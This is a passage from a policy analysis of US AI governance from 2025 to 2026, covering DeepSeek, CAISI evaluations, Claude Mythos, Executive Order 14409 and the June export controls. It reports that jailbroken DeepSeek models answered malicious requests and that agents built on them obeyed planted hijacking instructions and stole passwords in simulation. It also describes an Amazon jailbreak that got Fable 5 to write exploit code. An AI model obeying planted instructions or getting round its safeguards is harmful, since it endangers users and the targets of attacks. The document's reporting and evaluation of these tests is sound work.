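The committee hedged some of its claims more than its tone suggested. It called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models by *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. It wrote that R1 "appears to be" powered by Nvidia chips and that DeepSeek "reportedly" used tens of thousands that were "currently restricted". Some of these may have been legal when sold, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. Nine days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP dropped the hedges in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), writing that the investigation had "revealed" illicitly diverted chips.

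The AI Action Plan adopted some of the committee's concerns. It acknowledged that developers often cannot explain why a model gives a particular answer, and it recommended research on the problem. It also recommended encouraging American open-weight models, which had become more urgent now that a Chinese company had released one of the best. But most of the plan's more than ninety recommended actions had no deadline. The most visible results came from its instruction to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, to test Chinese models and publish its findings.

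### Proof that export controls fail, or that they are too weak

Opponents of export controls thought R1 had proved their case. DeepSeek had trained V3 in less than two months on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the American rules of 2022 by giving its leading chip slower links to other chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that let the chips calculate while they waited for data from one another. Limited access to chips seemed to have led them to work more efficiently. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, told a congressional committee that a Cold War approach helped no one, because "people figure out a way to do things differently, cheaper, and better". In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company had a financial interest in selling chips to China, called the controls a failure.

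Supporters of controls saw the same H800 chips as evidence that the first rules had been too loose, and the committee's claims about shell companies as evidence that enforcement was too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. Amodei argued that when training gets cheaper, companies spend the savings on training better models, so the country with more chips keeps its advantage.

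On R1 itself, supporters of the controls have the better argument, but only because R1 is such weak evidence. Chips bought legally in 2023 and used in 2024 cannot show whether the tighter rules of October 2023 worked. Supporters and sceptics alike should have expected a well-funded Chinese company with a large stock of chips to produce a good model around then. The length of the Chinese lag over several years is more informative. CAISI put it at about eight months in April 2026, close to Epoch's earlier average. The gap has therefore neither closed, as the sceptics might have predicted, nor widened much, though nobody knows how large it would have been without controls.

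### Below every threshold

R1's training can be compared with the reporting thresholds fairly precisely, because DeepSeek published so much about it. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters in use by the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and then by six. For V3 that gives

6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that V3's final training run used 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, which should require about 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million, so its claim about that run looks credible. Turning V3 into R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% more. The total computation is roughly a third of the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and a thirtieth of the American threshold of 10²⁶.

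So neither threshold would have given early warning of R1. If DeepSeek did train on the answers of American models, the count also leaves out the computing that went into those models. European officials could catch a model like R1 by lowering their threshold to about 3 × 10²⁴, but that would be a threshold shift, and it would also bring in many unremarkable models. The Commission could instead use its power to move a single model into the upper tier.

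No reporting threshold would have helped the Americans much, because Biden's order used a law that reaches companies under American jurisdiction, and DeepSeek had no duty to tell the Commerce Department anything. Such thresholds are useful for learning what domestic companies are building, but a government needs other sources for warning about a foreign rival. In this case it could have used the papers and previews that DeepSeek had published for free. The steady lag between American and Chinese models also allows a crude forecast that Chinese models will probably match today's best American ones in seven or eight months, and that anyone may be able to download them.

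### CAISI learns to measure the gap

CAISI published its first findings on DeepSeek in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models, including R1, with four American ones on 19 tests. The best American model did better on almost all of them and solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

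The safety results were worse for DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. AI agents built on it were also 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them, and in a simulation some sent phishing emails and stole passwords. Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and that DeepSeek was far behind. This was a political reading of respectable tests, though, and the same evaluation found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

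The second evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), used a better method. CAISI took it from school examinations, where it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The chance that a model solves a task depends on its ability minus the task's difficulty, and every 200 points of ability triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had roughly twelve times the odds of succeeding on a given task. V4 performed about as well as a model OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

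DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with American models only two months old. CAISI had chosen its tests before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on the ones that were not public. V4 did very well on mathematics competitions and badly on the less familiar tests. It solved 32% of the hard cybersecurity problems, while GPT-5.5 solved 71%. The finding on price had also changed, because V4 was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. CAISI found DeepSeek further behind than it claimed, but also more competitive on price than before, so the agency was probably measuring something real and not just becoming more or less alarmed.

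This is the clearest gain in discrimination from the R1 episode, but it may not remain public. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. CAISI did publish NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) the next month, a joint study with the British institute of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But by November CAISI had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials may still see the results, but outsiders can no longer check them, just as they can't check the CIA's unpublished record of its own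 accuracy.

### Late 2026: Huawei chips and Chinese models in American companies

DeepSeek has become less dependent on Nvidia, at least for running its models. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) examined how to run V3 and R1 on a cluster of 384 chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Chinese cloud providers have offered DeepSeek's models on Huawei's Ascend chips since February 2025. According to DeepSeek, the newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, December 2026). Training has been harder to move to Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on them, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. So American limits on chips like the H20, which are mainly useful for running models, probably matter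 less than they did in April 2025, while limits on the best training chips may still matter a lot.

Many American companies now run Chinese models. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of the House select committee on China and the House homeland security committee published a joint report that draws on documents from three companies. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had made significant use of 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on one from Moonshot AI. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the Moonshot model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

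The chairmen compared this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which a House committee had called a threat in 2012 and which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove. "In each case, the warning came early. The response came far too late," they wrote in the foreword to the report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They chose cases where they believe the warning was right, so the comparison cannot show how often such warnings are right. It is also a poor guide to how hard the models would be to remove. DoorDash said that replacing one model embedded in a larger system might take six months but that it could switch most of the others almost at once, which is much easier than removing equipment from thousands of radio towers. The committees also accept that the risk of customer data going to China is much lower because the companies run the models on servers in the United States.

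The chairmen's evidence about security is stronger. They report that in September an American developer found that the newest open model from Zhipu, another Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny adds that someone could remove most of Zhipu's safeguards for about $4,400. According to press reports cited in the foreword, an attacker who broke into several large South Korean banks that autumn used a hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The chairmen conclude that the United States can no longer assume a safe lead of six months in cybersecurity, although CAISI's broader measure had shown a lead of eight months in the spring. Both estimates can be true, since a country can lag by different amounts in different skills.

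By then, American agencies had also come to share the select committee's view of distillation, at least for the industry as a whole. In a joint advisory in September, they assessed that six leading Chinese developers had run industrial-scale campaigns to copy American models.

Much of the new report's advice repeats earlier recommendations. In April 2025 the select committee recommended that federal agencies stop buying and using Chinese AI models. Nineteen months later its chairman was still recommending a ban in federal systems, and had extended it to contractors' work for the government. The Action Plan had encouraged American open models in July 2025, but the two committees found that none yet matched the Chinese models on price and performance. The committees also asked for a standard way of recording which model a product contains, which would have helped in either year, because officials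 currently cannot say how widely American companies use Chinese models.

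## Claude Mythos, April to June 2026: from the announcement to Executive Order 14409 and the June restrictions

Few American officials seem to have read the papers that foreshadowed R1, but in April 2026 an American company warned them directly. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to have a head start.

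On the same day, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large banks to the Treasury. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs attended. Many were already in Washington for a trade association meeting. Bessent and Powell wanted to be sure the banks knew about the risk and were protecting their systems.

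Anthropic had briefed senior officials before the announcement, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until officials "have figured everything out". Anthropic's announcement mentioned talks with officials but no such agreement.

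### How much of a surprise was it?

AI models could find software flaws before Mythos Preview. Google researchers reported in 2024 that an AI agent had found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 112 bugs in the Firefox browser, all of them real. But Opus was bad at writing *exploits*, the code that uses a flaw to break into a system. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Anthropic in which models tried to exploit Firefox flaws that Mozilla, its maker, had since fixed. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

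This ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning; Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for it. In March the company had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That was accurate for Anthropic's best public model, but it would have misled an official about what the company would announce a month later.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Two years earlier, the best models could barely do beginners' hacking exercises, and no model could do an expert-level one before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved expert-level exercises 73% of the time. AISI had also built a simulated company network. An attacker needs 32 steps to take it over, which AISI estimated would be about 20 hours'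 work for a person. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The three completions alone are weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better than Opus 4.6. If both models were equally likely to finish, and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's about one time in ten. The difference in average steps and the Firefox result are more convincing.

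The simulated network had nobody defending it, and the test did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would get into a well-defended system. AISI staff also warned that tests without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026. These rates imply 2.8-fold and 5.9-fold increases over a year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both went well beyond even the faster trend, and AISI did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump. Anyone following the institute's work would have expected a model like Mythos, but somewhat later.

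So the specialists misjudged the date, while most politicians do not seem to have expected such a model at all. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* blames part of this on Trump's decision to drop Biden's rule that developers report dangerous test results to the Commerce Department. The rule would probably have added little in this case, because Anthropic went to the government voluntarily, but it would have mattered more with a company that preferred to keep quiet.

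Holding back Mythos Preview also gave Anthropic less time than it might have hoped. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's capabilities by early May, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

### The disputes of May

Early that month the White House was considering an order that would give the government a formal role in checking new models before release. Officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, and the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models. Days later CAISI's staff had to take down the web page about the agreements, and nobody told them why, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

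Officials disagreed about whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing, and about how far it should go. Hassett said that future models might have to go through a process "just like an FDA drug", with developers proving them safe before release. Other officials, including the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, played this down, and Hassett later said that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy.

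David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and still co-chair of his science council, thought the government should strengthen its own systems now rather than worry about the American laboratories, because Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities "within the next six months or so". Zhipu's open model had those abilities by September, as he had predicted.

Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May creating a voluntary system. Developers could ask the government whether a model was dangerous enough to need special handling, and give officials access to it before release. Fortune (2026) describes the pre-release period as up to 90 days, while SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as at least 90. About three hours before the signing ceremony, with some invited executives already flying to Washington, the White House called it off. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein,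 2026) reports that Sacks had telephoned the president that morning. He reportedly warned that a voluntary system could turn into licensing and give China the lead.

According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026), Trump told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly opposed it too, while OpenAI supported it. Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 others had urged him to make testing compulsory.

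### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The main change was to shorten the period from 90 days to 30.

Section 1, which sets out the order's purpose, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and acknowledges that advanced AI raises new national security considerations. It doesn't estimate how fast the danger is growing or state that the government might be unsure. The order addresses uncertainty only by directing officials to determine within 60 days which models are dangerous.

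Under Section 2 of the order, which covers defence, officials had 30 days, until 2 July, to prioritise protecting military, intelligence and civilian government systems. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had to issue binding directives to federal agencies and make it easier for rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities to get defensive tools. The Treasury had the same deadline to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws with companies that chose to take part.

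The clearinghouse addresses a bottleneck in fixing software flaws. Anthropic had found thousands of serious flaws by April, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. Part of the delay came from Anthropic having people check serious reports before sending them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers. If dozens of organisations scan the same programs with similar models, maintainers will also get many duplicate reports. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm which flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

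Section 3 required officials to develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks and defence by 1 August. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. The director must first consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and Pentagon officials. The Commerce Department, whose CAISI had the most experience of testing such models, has a consulting role in the section as a whole, but the director does not have to consult it on this decision.

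Officials also had to design a voluntary framework by the same date. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model was covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run power grids. The government would help choose those partners. Some press accounts placed the 30 days just before public release, but that may not be the case, because the order sets no length for the partners' stage.

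Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Section 5 is standard legal wording. It includes a statement, which became important within ten days, that the order does not affect departments' existing legal powers.

| Provision | Who decides or acts, and by when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Classified test of cyber capabilities | NSA and other agencies, 1 August | Could improve discrimination |
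| Early access for up to 30 days | Developers, if they choose | Could improve discrimination |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, 2 July | Better discrimination between real and apparent flaws, and faster repair |
| Definition of a covered frontier model | NSA director, 1 August | Sets a threshold, which can later move either way |
| Priority for AI-assisted hacking cases | Attorney general, no date | Lowers the threshold for prosecution |
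| Protection of government systems | Pentagon, CISA and others, 2 July | Reduces harm whether or not anyone gives a warning |
| Thirty-day maximum | Applies to the government's access | Limits how long officials can learn |
| No compulsory licensing under section 3 | Applies to all agencies | Limits action |

The classified test is the most promising of these for anticipation. Unlike a count of training operations, it measures the dangerous ability directly, and developers cannot prepare for it, just as DeepSeek could not prepare for CAISI's unpublished tests. But AISI's experience suggests that the test needs constant replacement, and outsiders cannot check it because it is secret. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, accept that combining a secret test with government selection of partners lets officials pick winners and losers.

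A bigger weakness is that the NSA director's designation of a covered frontier model does not require anyone to act. The developer may offer access and the government may examine the model, but the order does not say what anyone must do if the model turns out on day 29 to be extremely dangerous. Thirty days is probably enough to measure a model's abilities, but much too short to repair the flaws the model finds. Anthropic's own rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details.

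The licensing clause is also narrow, stating only that nothing "in this section" authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models. It does not forbid officials from requiring a licence under other laws, which section 5 left untouched.

### The memorandum of 5 June

Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence. It covers the government's use of AI, and its main instruction is to adopt the best models faster. Agencies had 120 days to rewrite their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get advanced models from several suppliers. The Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a move from putting governance first to putting speed first. In the terms used here, Trump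 had said he would rather adopt military AI too early than too late.

The memorandum also requires agencies to make sure no company can disable or degrade a model that American forces depend on, or prevent its use. Officials must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. Some experts read this as a response to Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year and was fighting in court.

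A few provisions could improve foresight. Intelligence agencies must prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI, as the House select committee had wanted after R1. The Pentagon and intelligence agencies must agree on standard methods for testing models. Each agency must also review its guidance every year, a useful requirement that the June order lacks.

### Eighteen days in June

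On 9 June Anthropic released two models that shared the same underlying network. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the public with *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that put both models under export controls.

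Accounts differ on what the government restricted. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) write in *The Next Mythos Moments* that the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's newest model. The companies' documents describe narrower restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter prohibited access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. It covered people inside the country because export law treats giving a foreigner controlled technology there as a "deemed export". Americans could legally have kept using both models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it shut off access for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

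On 26 June, OpenAI announced in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Next Web (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners and that the government had approved each by name, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government who was taking part. OpenAI agreed to the limits while officials were still designing the framework, and said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

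On the same day, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

The letter was based on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Just Security cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House.

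Anthropic repeated the test on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, even its own small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but anyone with access to those models could repeat the comparison. The Commerce Department's letter had not explained the concern in any detail. On the public evidence, the alarm about this jailbreak was false. The underlying model was still dangerous without its safeguards, as Anthropic said.

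Officials could still defend the decision, because a short suspension is easy to reverse. In the earlier example, a danger had a 20% chance of being real, the harm was 100 and acting cost 10. Suppose that officials can also suspend the model at a cost of 2 while they investigate, and then pay the 10 only if the danger is real. The average cost is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. If they leave the model running while they investigate, the average cost is 2 + 18q, where q is the chance that a real danger causes the harm before they finish. Suspension is therefore better whenever q is above about 11%. It could easily be that high for a jailbreak that criminals might copy within days.

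The problem is the 20% estimate of the chance that the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere. Trying the same prompts on older models would have lowered it a great deal. At 1%, the expected loss is about 2.1 from suspending and 1 from doing nothing. Anthropic had made at least a first comparison by the time it published its statement, also dated 12 June. CAISI could presumably have done the same before anyone sent a letter.

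Anthropic's remedy also involved a threshold, in this case for how readily its classifiers blocked requests. Before launch, it had deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. After the letter, it trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

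The company, along with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, also began drafting a scale that could help distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones. The scale considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Low scores on the first two would have shown that the Amazon report did not justify cutting off access worldwide.

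Lutnick's reasons for lifting the controls were vaguer. He wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). His letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw and DW reported, cites Anthropic's promises to look for security risks and cooperate with the government. Another developer could not tell from these statements what would get its model suspended or released.

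### Four readings of the same three months

In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, thought the order changed very little. They note that the leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, so the order mostly extends an existing practice to more agencies. They also doubted that the Treasury was the right home for the clearinghouse when most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. This is a fair reading of the order's text, but they were writing before 12 June, and a developer that relied on their reading would have been badly surprised by what the Commerce Department did next.

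*The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an expert comment for the London institute Chatham House, gives almost the opposite account. It describes a shift towards ad hoc government control that is bad for allies as well as companies. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it days later. Cutting off foreign safety institutes also leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, told Just Security that NSPM-11 already showed "conflicting impulses". Just Security points out that a week after the memorandum, the government made Anthropic do to American allies what the memorandum said no supplier must be able to do to the United States.

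The June restrictions fit this reading well, though "replaced" may be too strong a word for what happened to policy, since the framework meant to govern such cases was not due for another seven weeks. Not every reversal is a sign of disorder, either. Officials who suspend a model, test it and then restore it have learned something, and the complaint should be that they took these steps in the wrong order.

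Advocates of light regulation think the order was right to limit the government, because taking part delays a developer's release and a voluntary scheme can become a licensing requirement in practice. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours this approach, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. Officials would have had about six models to examine at any time with a 90-day review, and about two with a 30-day review. That is a strong argument for the shorter period, given how few testers CAISI has.

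The fear of hidden licensing also looked better founded after OpenAI's preview, which came 24 days after Trump signed the order. But Frazier and Rozenshtein had answered this argument in May, writing that a government with no settled process will still intervene, and under pressure will improvise and overreach. The Commerce Department's letter came 17 days after their article and relied on export law, which careful wording about voluntary frameworks could not have limited. Keeping the order weak therefore did not protect developers from what they most feared.

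Leicht and Phillips-Robins, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, see the underlying problem as a lack of capacity. An administration without testers, standards or plans can only crack down on a dangerous model or accept it. They consider Mythos an easy case, because companies with early access could patch their software within weeks. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment against an engineered disease take far longer to produce. Developers of open models cannot rely on safeguards, since users can remove them, or recall a model once people have downloaded it.

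They also worry that the June restrictions could discourage developers from disclosing dangers. Anthropic had told the government about its model's dangers, and two months later the government suspended its products. A company that finds alarming biological abilities in its next model, and has no legal duty to report them, might keep quiet, and officials would then regulate only what they happened to hear about.

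Their account explains more of what happened than the others do, but it understates the capacity the United States had that June. Anthropic says that American officials and AISI had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and CAISI was able to test them again within days. No rule required anyone to consult these testers before sending the letter. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend more staff and voluntary reviews at CAISI. These would produce better evidence about the next model, but officials could still act without looking at that evidence.

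## After Executive Order 14409: the unpublished framework, the September accord and the next surprises

Executive Order 14409 gave American officials 30 days to strengthen cyber defences and 60 days to set up a way of testing new models. Before the 60 days ran out, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, so officials faced a new surprise before they had finished responding to the last one.

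### The 30-day tasks

CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, moved fastest. On 4 June its acting director, Nick Andersen, promised a binding directive within days, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026). CISA (2026) issued it on 10 June, three weeks before the deadline. Federal civilian agencies must now repair the riskiest software flaws quickly, some within three days, and can postpone minor ones. ExecutiveGov reports that they have 180 days to comply, until 7 December. CISA built the directive from two older ones and published it eight days after Trump signed the order, so its staff had presumably started before the order. The directive is still a good response to uncertainty, because ranking flaws by risk helps agencies separate dangerous flaws from minor ones, and fast repairs help against attackers nobody has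 foreseen.

The White House announced the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws, now called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was twelve days after the deadline, though officials may have formed the clearinghouse before then. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute helped build the system through which outsiders report flaws that AI models have found, and that officials will also use closed models, including Mythos, to look for flaws. The White House (2026) promised patching at an unprecedented speed and scale, using existing resources, but its announcement gave no figures. The most useful figure will be how many flaws maintainers repair, because in April they had fully patched fewer than 1% of those Anthropic had found.

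Other tasks were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether they had been done. In the order itself, for example, Trump told the defence secretary to take "appropriate and expeditious action" to protect military systems.

### A framework that companies could read but not copy

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary testing framework had been ready by the 1 August deadline but would not say what was in it. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Trump had ordered officials to classify the test of cyber capabilities, but he had not told them to keep the framework secret.

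The next day staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few other companies reviewed the framework at the White House. Some companies had already sent back edits to a draft, but nobody at the meeting could scan or photograph the final text, and by September they were mostly relying on memory. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had just lost its early access to American models for 17 days.

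Most of what the public knows comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which drew on interviews with people briefed on the meetings. A covered frontier model must be closed (its developer does not publish the weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. Officials did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The National Security Agency may have a precise threshold, since the order lets it keep that secret, but a developer that has not seen it cannot tell in advance whether its model will be covered. One industry source told Axios, in a second *Scoop* that September, that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a frontier model when they were making one.

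Officials have a fair reason to hide the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly. But publishing who conducts a review, how long it takes and what happens afterwards would not help anyone cheat, and it would let people outside the government hold officials to the procedure. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions.

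Open models are exempt, and officials wrote into the framework that it does not restrict them after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that the models worrying Washington most are open ones from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. But a voluntary American scheme could not have reached those companies anyway, so the exemption mainly affects American developers of open models. Some welcome it because they will face fewer obstacles, while others fear customers will prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

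Officials asked companies to submit models for review when they were nearly ready for release. They can examine a model for up to 30 days, during which the company must keep it in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Few other American rules affect a company's internal use of an unreleased model. But these requirements apply only at the end of development, and by then the company's staff have usually been running the model on difficult tasks for weeks or months.

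### Why Conner calls it licensing

Adam Conner works on technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research institute in Washington. In August he argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme was voluntary in name only. He cited the June export controls on Anthropic's models and the limited release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on X with the words "Bad news". The administration approved a broad release of the model on 8 July. Officials had thus decided what standard a model must meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it, and every developer had seen what could happen to a company that displeased them. Timothy Lee had reached the same conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* on 29 June, while OpenAI was still waiting for approval (Lee, 2026).

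Conner's description fits June and July well. It is harder to apply to the framework, because the three models whose clearance is public (Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6) were all cleared before officials finished writing it. Developers have since released stronger models, including OpenAI's Astra, the first to reach the company's highest level of cybersecurity risk. But companies do not have to disclose whether officials examined a model, so the public cannot tell how many reviews have taken place or whether any changed a release.

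"Licensing" may even be too generous a term for the arrangement, because a regulator that issues licences normally publishes its criteria, gives reasons for refusals and allows appeals. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with compulsory disclosure and review by the courts. His main fear is favouritism. Officials who choose in secret which organisations get early access could, for instance, give one political party a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other.

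Critics on the right are also unhappy. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan that the result looked "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's order, which had only required companies to report. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, has co-sponsored a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, that would put a civilian agency in charge.

### The September order and accord

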